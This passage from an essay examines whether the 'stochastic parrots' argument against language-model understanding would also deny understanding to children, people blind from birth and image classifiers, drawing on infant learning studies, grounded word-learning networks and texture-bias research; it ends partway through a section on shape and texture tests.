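Someone who gives up the general premise can still doubt that language models understand, but can't base that doubt solely on the fact that the models learned from patterns. *Against LLM Reductionism* recommends dropping the phrases "pattern matching" and "stochastic parrots" altogether because they describe language models badly. A sceptic who took this advice could still point to particular things that a model gets wrong.

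Most defenders of the parrots argument would rather narrow the premise. There are four main candidates for what rules out understanding:

- **Input that is form only.** Nothing understands language if all it ever received was linguistic form, without anything that the language is about.
- **An objective that is prediction only.** Nothing understands if its training rewarded it only for predicting the next piece of its input.
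- **No model of the world.** Nothing understands if none of its internal states correspond to how things are.
- **No communicative intent.** Nothing understands language if it never has anything that it wants to get across to somebody.

Each of these would replace line 2, and line 1 would have to change with it. For example, a sceptic who chooses the premise about form has to show that the system received only form, which is false of a chatbot that also learned from images. One candidate can also be true of a system when another is false. If engineers train a text-only model further by running the code it writes and rewarding code that works, prediction is no longer its only objective, but it is debatable whether its input is still only form.

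To answer the charge, a sceptic needs a narrower premise that applies to the language model but not to the child, and must explain why the feature that separates them matters to understanding. The explanation can't be that the feature gives the right answer about machines. A premise that only separates the two is easy to find. For example, "Nothing made of silicon that learned only from patterns understands" does so, but gives no reason to think that silicon matters.

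### Does the charge hit its target?

The charge is a good one against the popular argument. Anyone who says that a chatbot can't understand because it only matches patterns needs to explain why the same isn't true of a child. The charge is much weaker against the 2021 paper, because the paper's premises about form and communicative intent were already narrower. Bender and colleagues mentioned probability to describe how a language model chooses words, but never claimed that learning from probabilities rules out understanding.

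Bender and colleagues seem to have believed that other kinds of system might come closer to understanding language. They complained that work on language models was taking time away from "meaning capturing approaches" to tasks that depend on meaning, and from the long-term goal of general language understanding systems. That would be an odd complaint if they thought no system could learn to understand. They also described how human communication works before denying that language models do anything similar, so they gave a reason for treating people differently.

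Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the premise about form separately, under the name "sensory grounding". They quote Bender and Koller and give several replies that don't depend on how people learn. What they call the stochastic parrots challenge is therefore the 2021 argument without its main premise. This is a reasonable way to organise a paper, since many people do use the phrase for the rest of the argument. But a reader who sees only the reply about overgeneralisation could easily conclude that Bender and her co-authors had overlooked children.

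Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest reading the argument as a claim about what training selects for. According to teleosemantic theories, an internal state represents something if natural selection, or a similar process, favoured that state for tracking it. For example, toads with an internal state that responds to small, dark, moving objects were better at catching flies. On this reading, the sceptic objects that training a language model favours whatever predicts the next word, whether or not it tracks the world. The charge of overgeneralisation is weak against this objection, because natural selection did favour people who could keep track of food and predators, and training rewards an image classifier for naming the object in the picture.

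The two sides also address different questions. Bender and colleagues wrote about whether there is any meaning behind the text that a language model produces. Goldstein and Levinstein say in a footnote that whether the output is meaningful is separate from whether the model has beliefs and desires, since a person can have both without knowing any French. A language model might therefore represent the world internally even if its text had no meaning in the sense that concerned Bender and colleagues.

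Critics of the 2021 paper have stronger objections available than that people learn from patterns. They could look for a person who understands something she knows only through language, such as an adult blind from birth who talks competently about colour. They could also reject the paper's idea of meaning. The computational linguist Christopher Manning told Weil that it is too narrow to say that words get their meaning only from things outside language. In his view, a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. If he is right, a large collection of text contains a great deal of meaning, and the premise about form is false regardless of how children learn.

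### Seven kinds of parrot

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase, and gives a verdict on the current health of each.

| Version | What the speaker claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics about which tokens come after which | Dead |
| Optimisation-artifact | Training produced surface patterns that look like reasoning and will break down in unfamiliar conditions | Ill or dead |
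| Unreasoning | The process inside the model is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | The model can't really revise its beliefs, because its parameters don't change after training | Dead |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social normative | The model isn't answerable for what it says, so it takes no part in giving reasons | Caged, but unkillable |
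| Spiritual | The model lacks a non-computational ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul | Unkillable |

The essay argues that the optimisation-artifact version overgeneralises. Evolution and individual development shaped human thought, so human thought is also a product of optimisation, and the sceptic has to say which kinds of optimisation can produce reasoning. The same reply would fail against several of the other versions, because they rest on features that people have and models are said to lack. People revise their beliefs throughout their lives, and we hold them to account for what they say.

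Two people arguing about stochastic parrots can confuse different versions of the argument without noticing. Suppose a sceptic says that a chatbot only matches patterns, and a critic replies that people do too. The sceptic answers that a person can take responsibility for her words. That may be a good point, but it belongs to the social version of the argument and doesn't defend the claim about patterns, which the sceptic has dropped without saying so. The critic, meanwhile, may wrongly believe that the reply about patterns refuted every version of the argument.

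*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* mostly blames the sceptics. It calls them a "conflationary alliance", Andrew Critch's term for groups that seem to agree because they share an ambiguous word. Some sceptics want to say that language models are simple, others that society needs somebody to hold responsible, and these groups would disagree about what evidence should change their minds. Bender isn't always consistent either. The essay notes that her 2025 book with Alex Hanna dismisses the models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", which sounds like the Markovian version.

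But none of the essay's seven versions is the claim that a system with only form has no access to meaning, although the 2021 paper relies mostly on that claim. Bender and Koller's argument appears only in a footnote. The essay still concludes that most of the support for the parrots argument disappears once we separate the versions.

On the page before the paper's definition, Bender and colleagues contrast older models, which usually looked at five or fewer preceding words, with newer ones that take in far more text and can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. It is therefore also too hasty to read the definition as describing a Markov chain, here meaning a table of how often one token follows another. They knew the technology had changed, but thought the change made no difference to meaning.

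### If the charge succeeds

If the charge succeeds and children do learn only from patterns in the relevant sense, then line 2 of the schema is false, because at least one thing that learned only from patterns understands. That would remove one reason to deny that language models understand, but it would give no reason to think that they do, just as finding a mistake in an argument that a bridge is unsafe doesn't show that the bridge is safe.

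People learn from patterns and understand, but it doesn't follow that language models understand because they also learn from patterns. If it did, a spam filter that learns from patterns would understand email. Altman's slogan makes this easy to miss. Goldstein and Levinstein avoid the mistake by basing their case that language models represent the world on experiments that examine and alter the models' internal activity. Even with that evidence, they consider it inconclusive whether the models have minds.

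## Would the argument deny understanding to human learners?

People learn a lot from patterns, as Goldstein and Levinstein say. The best-known evidence comes from infants too young to talk.

### Two minutes of made-up words

Speakers don't leave reliable gaps between words, so an infant who hears "pretty baby" has to discover somehow that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" is not. Syllables within a word tend to follow one another more regularly than syllables on either side of a word boundary, because many different words can come after "pretty". Psychologists measure this regularity with the transitional probability from one syllable, X, to the next, Y:

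P(Y | X) = (frequency of XY) / (frequency of X)

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants could find words using only the probability that one syllable follows another. They played 24 eight-month-olds two minutes of synthesised speech, in a monotone and without pauses. The speech repeated four invented three-syllable words in random order, for a total of 180 words, and part of it ran "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same syllable, so the transitional probability was 1. Each word could be followed by any of the other three, so the probability between words was 0.33.

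The researchers then played a single three-syllable string repeatedly and timed how long each infant looked at a light blinking on the same side as the sound. Infants in this kind of test often attend longer to something new. On average, they listened for 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to strings of the same syllables in an order they had never heard.

A second experiment, with 24 other infants, was harder. It replaced the unfamiliar strings with "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two syllables of another. The infants had heard these sequences too, but only where two words met. They listened to the part-words for 7.60 seconds and to the words for 6.77. The differences are less than a second, though statistically significant.

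The infants had also heard each word about three times as often as each part-word, so they might just have recognised the more common string. In a 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, the same researchers made some words more common than others so that they could compare words and part-words that the infants had heard equally often. The infants still told them apart, which suggests that they were using transitional probabilities.

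A table of transitional probabilities is a primitive language model, since it predicts each syllable from the one before. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, stresses that the infants had no instruction, reinforcement or feedback, and says that dozens of later studies confirmed the effect in other senses, domains and species. Some early learning therefore happens without correction, and a sceptic has to allow for this when arguing that children differ from language models because their parents correct them.

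But the infants learned only where one sound sequence ended and the next began. "Bidaku" doesn't mean anything, and the researchers never showed them an object to go with it. In Bender and Koller's terms, the infants learned something about form from form, which is what Bender and Koller say language models do.

The ability isn't specific to language or to people. Kirkham and colleagues (2002) describe experiments in which eight-month-olds picked up the same kind of regularity in sequences of tones, and adult cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, picked it up in the speech that Saffran and her colleagues had used. Tamarins don't go on to learn English, so sensitivity to these statistics isn't enough for understanding. The infant studies show that children who will later understand language begin partly by learning patterns in sound, but they aren't a counterexample to the claim that nothing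 understands if it learned only from patterns.

### Words and the things in view

To learn what "ball" means, a child has to connect the sound with balls, but what she sees when she hears the word usually leaves several possible meanings. It could refer to the dog beside the ball, the colour red or rolling. She can narrow these down by comparing occasions. If she hears "ball" when a ball and a dog are in view, and later when a ball and a cup are in view, only the ball was there both times. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. The child is still learning patterns, but these patterns connect words with the world.

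In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this kind of learning could achieve with one child's experience. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of the footage, the researchers extracted about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances addressed to the child, which they used in transcribed form.

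Their network has two parts, one for images and one for words. Each part turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that a frame and an utterance get similar embeddings if they come from the same moment and dissimilar ones if they don't. Nobody labels the objects in the frames. If "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, the word's embedding should gradually become similar to those for pictures of balls.

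Vong and colleagues tested the network roughly as psychologists test small children. They gave it a word and four frames, and counted the frame whose embedding was most similar to the word's as its choice. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 kinds of object and place from the child's surroundings, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, scored 66.7 percent on the same test.

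The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background. It averaged 34.7 percent over 64 kinds of object and scored above 50 percent on only 16. CLIP scored 99.4 percent. So the network could apply some words to things that looked unlike anything in the child's home, though not reliably.

One control resembles Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a model that gets text and photographs separately. Vong and colleagues trained a version of their network on the same frames and utterances but shuffled the pairs, so the words no longer went with what the child was seeing. It scored 26.7 percent, close to chance. Bender and Koller would have predicted this result, but it doesn't prove their general claim. The shuffled pairs gave the network wrong connections rather than none, and its training method had no other way of matching words to images.

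The network confused "hand" with sand, because adults mostly mentioned the child's hand while the child was playing in sand. A child has other ways to tell them apart, since she can move her hand at will but not the sand.

This result challenges the popular version of the parrots argument, which holds that pattern learning can never connect words with things. The network learned some of these connections using a general method of association, with no built-in knowledge of language. But matching "ball" to pictures of balls is a small part of understanding the word, and Vong and colleagues explicitly leave out its links to beliefs, intentions and general knowledge. The network also learned from images as well as words, rather than from form alone, so the study is compatible with Bender and Koller's argument.

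### Does it work for other children?

A single child's footage could be unusually easy to learn from. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, using speech-recognition software to transcribe the speech. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 kinds of things that all three children had encountered. The best accuracies for the three children's networks were 51, 49 and 43 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

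Training on about three and a half times as much data from the original child as in the 2024 study helped surprisingly little, and accuracy on the earlier test was 63.2 percent. Vong and Lake suggest that the new videos mostly showed more of the same scenes, and that some test categories may be difficult for any model.

Another objection is that the 2024 network went through the shuffled recordings up to 400 times, whereas a child lives through each moment once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a network on the footage in chronological order. Accuracy fell to 27.5 percent, close to chance, when they used the 2024 method without storing or repeating anything. Their own method,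 which divides the video into events and replays stored material, reached 43.4 percent. The original method with hundreds of repetitions reached 57.3 percent in the same comparison.

This answers Bowers only in part. The network's memory could hold frames equivalent to 60 percent of the video, and the software replayed them during training. When the researchers cut the visual memory to 12 percent, accuracy fell to 38.5 percent. Children also remember what they see, but they presumably don't store pictures of more than half of it.

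Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of vision-language model on 863 hours of video from a larger collection of infant recordings, and both scored near chance on a new test of words and grammar. Models trained on a similar number of captioned photographs scored nearly as well as CLIP. The test includes rare words and whole sentences, so it is harder than picking out a ball in the child's own home. This may explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

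Lin and colleagues also measured how closely the speech in each collection matched the accompanying images. They used CLIP to score the real pairs and then shuffled pairs, and calculated how far apart the two sets of scores were on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and infant video scored 0.012, which means that CLIP's scores hardly distinguished the infants' real pairs from random ones. But CLIP compares words with a single image, and a child may also use what happened a moment earlier, what she is holding or where her mother is looking. The low score shows that captions are a poor guide to children's experience, but not that the experience itself is close to random.

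Given these studies, a sceptic can reasonably argue that children do more than current networks do. But the studies don't identify what more children do, so critics of the parrots argument can reply that better pattern learning might be enough to explain the difference.

### The people who talk to the child

In her 2026 slides, Bender calls comparisons between language models and children misleading because children learn language in "socially rich, socially situated interactions", which the models lack. Her 2020 paper with Koller gives the evidence, much of it about joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so.

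In work that Bender and Koller cite, the psychologist Dare Baldwin found that toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new label from an adult who was attending to an object with them, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Other researchers found that toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named whatever the child was already looking at.

Joint attention could help a child work out which of the many things in view a word refers to. Vong and Lake found a hint of this in the recordings of the child whose data gave the worst results, where the parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. The researchers note that children can learn words by overhearing them, but often only when the word is relevant to what they can see.

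Bender and Koller also draw on Patricia Kuhl's research on infants learning sounds from another language. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu had nine-month-old American infants spend 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Infants normally become worse at hearing distinctions that their own language doesn't use. These infants could still distinguish two Mandarin consonants, and did so better than a group who had heard only English in their sessions. Other infants watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers using the same materials, and the recordings had no measurable effect.

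Kuhl and her colleagues tested whether infants could tell sounds apart, so their study, like the one with "bidaku", is not about meaning. Their result is also a little puzzling, because infants in the "bidaku" study learned from a loudspeaker in two minutes. The tasks differ a good deal, though, and recognising a familiar sequence immediately after hearing it may be much easier than keeping a distinction that one's own language ignores. Still, the Mandarin result does not show that infants learn nothing from recorded speech.

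A live speaker might help simply by holding the infant's attention. If so, the benefit would have little bearing on machines, which process all their training data whether or not it is interesting. Or her gaze and responses might provide information that a recording lacks, and that a machine trained on text would lack too. Baldwin's screen experiment favours the second explanation for learning words, since the toddlers heard the label in both conditions but had a clue to what it referred to in only one.

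Even so, evidence about how people learn a language doesn't show what understanding it consists of. Almost everyone learns to swim from another person, but someone who learned alone in a lake could swim too. Bender and Koller need a further reason to think that language is different. Bender has one, because she regards communication itself as a joint activity, not just as something people learn through joint activity.

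### What infants bring, and how much they hear

Children may also start with more than a general ability to pick up patterns. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that the language a child hears is too incomplete to explain what she ends up knowing, so some of the knowledge must be innate. Saffran, Aslin and Newport presented their results as a reason to attribute more of language learning to experience, but they also suggested that some early development might come from "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms", which learn from data but find some patterns more readily than others.

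Psychologists have proposed several such biases for word learning. For example, children may expect different words to have different meanings, or expect a new noun to apply to things of the same shape. Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can start learning words without these biases. They don't deny that the biases exist, and they suggest that adding them might improve a network like theirs.

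In *Objects Before Words* (2026), researchers gave a network a built-in way to pick out possible objects in each frame and follow them briefly around each utterance. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the 2024 model on a test from the same child's recordings. The gain is small, though an infant's expectations about objects may be much richer than those the researchers built into the network.

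If children are born with useful expectations, they don't learn only from patterns, so a sceptic can argue that the popular argument doesn't apply to them. But the sceptic has to explain why inherited expectations matter for understanding and not just for the speed of learning. A language model's design also favours some patterns over others. It may favour the wrong ones, but that is a more specific objection than that the model learned from patterns.

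The difference in quantity is easier to measure. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between two and seven million words a year, so a five-year-old has heard roughly 10 to 35 million. Vong and Lake contrast the millions of words children learn from with the billions or even trillions used to train large language models. At seven million words a year, a person would need more than 140,000 years to hear a trillion.

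The comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from, since she also spends thousands of hours seeing, touching and moving. It is still good evidence that children and language models learn in different ways, or from different kinds of information. Some researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer, for instance through the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train language models on 10 to 100 million words. The best results show how much a model can learn about grammar and other things from so little text.

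However, a learner that needs a lot of data can still come to understand. A person who takes a thousand lessons to learn to drive can drive at the end of them. The amount of data language models need is a good reason to doubt that they are realistic models of children, but a sceptic about their understanding needs a different argument. Bender and Koller don't rely on the amount of data either, because they say that no amount of form would be enough.

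### What people blind from birth know about appearance

A sighted child can connect "yellow" with yellow things they see. Someone blind from birth has to learn about colour mainly from what other people say, and is therefore the closest human case, at least for colour words, to a learner who has only words. The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind might learn facts about colours but would not understand colour.

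The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have tested this. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the animal whose shape didn't belong with the others.

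Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about every aspect of animals' appearance except colour, on which they disagreed most. This pattern is odd if blind people mostly remember descriptions they have heard, such as "elephants are grey". Sighted people in the study put animals' colours into words more easily than their shapes or textures, so colour should have been the easiest to learn from descriptions.

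Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they can infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, and something about its shape because it flies. An animal's colour is harder to infer this way.

In a published reply, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) suggested another possible source. They found that the distribution of animal names in large collections of text was related to the participants' judgements about appearance, so blind people might pick up such information from patterns in how others talk, without hearing explicit descriptions. Kim and her colleagues answered that a learner would still have to infer appearance from those patterns. The exchange matters for the parrots argument because both sides agreed that language contains a good deal of indirect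 information about how things look.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested more than whether people knew the colours of particular things. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two cars. They also gave similar explanations, for example that a stop sign's colour helps people recognise it, while a car works in any colour. Both groups made similar inferences about invented objects.

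So the blind participants understood a lot about why things have the colours they do, even when they were unsure which colours those were. By contrast, a person who merely repeated what she had heard would probably know that bananas are yellow, because people say so, but have nothing to say about an object nobody had described. Locke was wrong to think that learning about colour from other people could produce only a stock of facts.

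These results count against the premise that nobody understands a word without having perceived what it refers to. They are less of a problem for Bender and Koller, whose premise concerns a learner who has only ever had access to form. A person born blind has held and eaten bananas, and has felt fur and feathers. She has stood at road junctions while cars stopped. When somebody tells her that a stop sign is red so that drivers will notice it, she can connect the word "red" with what she already knows about drivers, stopping and noticing. She has also learned language from people who handed her things, answered her questions and noticed when she was confused.

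In Michael's version of the octopus story, the animal needs a few demonstrations on land before it can apply colour words. A blind person never gets the demonstration for colour, but she has equivalents for much of her other vocabulary, while a text-only model has none. The blind person's case shows that a learner can extend her understanding through language to things she has never perceived. No human case can settle whether a learner could do this with no starting point outside language, because nobody learns from text alone.

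Even deafblind people don't learn language from form alone. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, later described the moment when she grasped that things had names. Her teacher was spelling "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, so she felt both the linguistic form and the thing it referred to.

### Which parts of human concepts do language models recover?

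If blind people can learn so much about appearance through language, language models might also be able to learn about it from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with two sets of ratings that psychologists had collected, one from 829 people and the other from about 3,500.

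Some ratings had little directly to do with the senses or the body, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience the thing a word refers to through each sense, or how much they use a given part of the body when they deal with it. People see and smell a flower, for instance, and might also pick it with their hands.

The models' ratings were most similar to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that language alone leaves out part of human concepts, and that other kinds of input can supply some of what is missing.

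The study gives Bender and Koller some support, since the gaps appear roughly where one would expect if text carries little information about bodily experience. But it measures how closely the models' ratings agree with the average person's, which isn't the same as understanding. A person can understand "trumpet" and still give an unusual answer about how much she uses her mouth when she thinks of one. The models were also commercial chatbots whose developers had trained them in ways besides predicting text, so the results don't isolate the effects of learning from form.

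The study doesn't compare the models with blind people either. If it had, the two would probably have differed most on movement, where the models did worst. A blind person has used her hands, mouth and feet all her life. Vision is the only sense that she and a text-only model both lack, and sharing that lack doesn't make the rest of their knowledge similar.

### Is the comparison itself demeaning?

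Some people have nevertheless cited the experience of blind and deafblind people to argue that language models might understand. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas did so in a 2021 essay, *Do large language models understand us?* According to Bender, he likened language models to deafblind people and called the belief that one particular sense is essential "modality chauvinism". He drew on the writings of Keller and of Daniel Kish, a blind man who navigates by clicking his tongue and listening to the echoes, to argue that people can develop concepts without any given sense. Bender says that people were still making the argument in 2026, citing a comment by Chen and colleagues that *Nature* published on 2 February of that year.

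Bender replies that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models are like people, with internal lives and relationships. She also says the analogy dehumanises blind and deafblind people, because it likens them, specifically on the basis of their disability, to something that plainly isn't human.

In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) makes a related complaint about the question of whether people are stochastic parrots too. She reports that people often put it to her on Twitter and by email, for instance by asking how they can know that she isn't just reflecting back patterns of language use. She calls the question "inherently dehumanizing" and argues that the people who ask it surely experience their own agency when they speak, but cast doubt on hers.

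Part of Bender's reply concerns the logic of the comparison, and it works against one kind of argument. Someone might argue that because deafblind people understand without being able to see or hear, language models might too. This gives us hardly any reason to accept the conclusion, since a stone can't see or hear either. It's plausible that deafblind people understand because of everything else about them, including their experience of touch and their relationships with other people. Anyone who wants to extend the conclusion to language models has to show that the models also have something that makes understanding plausible.

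A critic can make a more modest point by citing people born blind as a counterexample to the claim that nobody can understand words for things they have never seen. That reply is correct, and would be even if everyone who made it were being offensive. It doesn't require any similarity between blind people and language models, and Bender's remark about internal lives doesn't answer it. She doesn't need to answer it, because the argument she made with Koller never required sight.

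The charge of dehumanisation is a moral objection to how people treat others when they make a comparison, which can be insulting even when it is accurate in the respect the speaker had in mind. There is good reason to take the charge seriously, because others have often doubted the abilities of people with disabilities, and a blind reader may reasonably object to appearing in an essay mainly as evidence about software. A writer can usually make the logical point by saying what deafblind people know and how they came to know it, without saying that language models are like them.

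But the moral objection can't show which premise of the parrots argument is true, and it fits some versions of the question much better than others. Someone who sincerely asks how they can know that Bender isn't a parrot is doubting her mind, or pretending to. Someone who makes the overgeneralisation objection assumes that she understands. Bender defines dehumanisation partly as a failure to perceive another person as fully human, and by that definition the overgeneralisation objection isn't dehumanising. It may be impossible to tell the two apart in a short message on Twitter, which perhaps explains why Bender treats them alike.

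## Would it deny understanding to vision models?

Goldstein and Levinstein's other example is the computer vision model, which is in one respect a better test than a child. A sceptic can say that a child didn't learn only from patterns, because she had innate expectations or parents who corrected her. This objection hardly applies to an image classifier. Its design favours some patterns over others, as a language model's does, but it learns everything else from regularities in its training pictures.

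### How an image classifier learns

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Researchers often shrink photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before giving them to an image classifier, so its only input is 150,528 numbers.

Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. The first layer of a CNN slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. A filter produces a high value wherever the pixels under it fit its pattern, which might be an edge between dark and light. Later layers apply more filters to the results, so they can respond to combinations such as a corner or a patch of fur. The last layer gives every category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

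Engineers often train classifiers on ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Suppose an untrained network receives a photograph of a tabby cat and assigns "tabby cat" a probability of 0.001. The penalty is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. After many small adjustments to its parameters, the network might assign "tabby cat" a probability of 0.9, which would lower the penalty to about 0.1.

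An image classifier is trained in much the same way as a language model, but it receives a picture instead of the preceding text and predicts a category instead of the next token. Nobody tells the network that whiskers help identify a cat. The main difference is that people have to label the photographs, whereas ordinary text already contains the next token.

### Models that learn from images and text

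CLIP, the vision-language model that Vong and colleagues used for comparison, learns by matching embeddings of images and texts, much as their own network did. The training software takes a batch of images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption out of all those in the batch. A second penalty, of the same form, covers the choice of the right image for each caption.

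In a common design for chatbots that accept pictures, software cuts the picture into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers like those the model uses for tokens, and puts these lists in front of the text. The model then predicts the next token as before, but the probabilities now also depend on the picture. After "She filled the kettle and put it on the", a photograph of a campsite should make "fire" more likely and "hob" less likely.

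All these models learn from many examples to give the right answer a higher probability. If learning only from patterns ruled out understanding, the classifier, the vision-language model and the text-only model would all lack it.

### Representing a cat and understanding what a cat is

A sceptic can accept without much embarrassment that the classifier lacks understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein can accept this too, since they claim only that vision models represent features of the world.

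A sceptic about language models could start from the general premise that learning only from patterns never produces representations of the world, or from the premise that it never produces understanding. A vision model can be a counterexample to the first premise but not the second, so critics of the sceptic's argument still need the example of the child to refute the second.

The vision model counts against the argument only if it represents something, and people often saying that it does isn't proof. Goldstein and Levinstein's standard is that a representation has truth conditions, so it is accurate if the world is one way and inaccurate if it is another. A classifier's internal "cat" state seems to meet this standard. It usually occurs when there is a cat in the picture, it leads to the answer "cat", and it can occur by mistake when the animal is a fox. A sceptic could reply that the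 state is only correlated with cats, as smoke is with fire, and that its response to a fox is a mistake only from the point of view of the engineers, who wanted a cat detector. But few people who doubt that chatbots understand also want to defend that view of image recognition.

If the classifier does represent cats, we can't conclude that a language model lacks representations just because it learned statistically. This matters for readers who take the 2021 paper's remark about a "model of the world" as a claim about the network's internal workings. It doesn't affect the reason Bender and her co-authors gave, that the training data contain only form.

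Representing something doesn't imply understanding it. A classifier that labels a photograph "tabby cat" has no means of registering that cats eat, have kittens or belong to people. Anyone who cites the vision comparison to show that language models might understand needs a further premise, perhaps that understanding consists of having enough representations with the right connections between them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't need this premise, because they are defending a claim about representation.

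### Are pixels form?

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, so a photograph of a printed page is form, but a photograph of a cat isn't. Both photographs reach a network as arrays of numbers, and so does text, because software replaces every token with a number before the model processes it. The numerical format therefore can't be the difference between pictures and sentences.

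A better candidate is how images come about. Light bounces off a cat, passes through a lens and sets the values of the pixels. If the cat had been lying down, the values would have been different. This works even if nobody knows what a cat is, and a wildlife camera can do it in a forest with no people in it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats also cause text about cats, though less directly. A cat knocks over a vase, its owner complains about it online, and the complaint ends up in a training set. This indirectness isn't a serious objection, since a photograph may also pass through a lot of equipment and editing before it reaches a network.

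A more important difference is that a person decides what is worth writing down. People write about things that don't exist, such as dragons, and leave out what everyone knows. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, calls this omission reporting bias, and cites a finding that text represents colour worst for things that have only one typical colour, such as strawberries. A photograph of a strawberry shows that it is red whether or not anyone thought this worth mentioning. But people also choose what to photograph, and they draw dragons. Philosophers disagree about which causal links give an internal state its content, but the difference between text and images looks more like one of degree than of kind.

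During training, the classifier's label "tabby cat" is only a category number, and the engineers keep the list showing what it stands for. The network connects that number with pictures of cats, so it has a link between a symbol and something outside language, which a text-only model never gets. Yet hardly anyone would say it understands the words "tabby cat". Such a link may be necessary for understanding a word, but the classifier suggests it isn't enough.

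### A cat with an elephant's skin

It is also unclear whether a classifier's "cat" state stands for cats or for something that usually comes with them in photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, investigated this by using software to repaint pictures of one object with the surface patterns of another. One picture had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a CNN, gave that picture a probability of 63.9 percent for "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

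The full test had 1,280 such pictures, 80 for each of 16 categories. The researchers made them only from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer. The whole study, including several other experiments, had 48,560 trials with 97 people.

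To score the test, Geirhos and colleagues ignored answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated what share of the rest matched the shape:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

People scored 95.9 percent. ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9.

A further experiment suggested that the photographs were responsible, not the method of learning. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right category was among its top five guesses 70 percent of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10 percent of the time on the repainted version. A network can evidently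 classify many ordinary photographs correctly without using an object's overall shape, so training on them does little to make it use shape.

### Was it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up much more of the picture than the shape did. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

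*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the complaint about backgrounds. Removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores by about as much as training on repainted pictures had. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people often disagreed about which texture the original pictures showed. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

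Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture by smoothing away fine surface detail. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, 3 by 3 for overall shape and 6 by 6 for the shapes of parts. Twenty people took the same test. The figures are percentages of each viewer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

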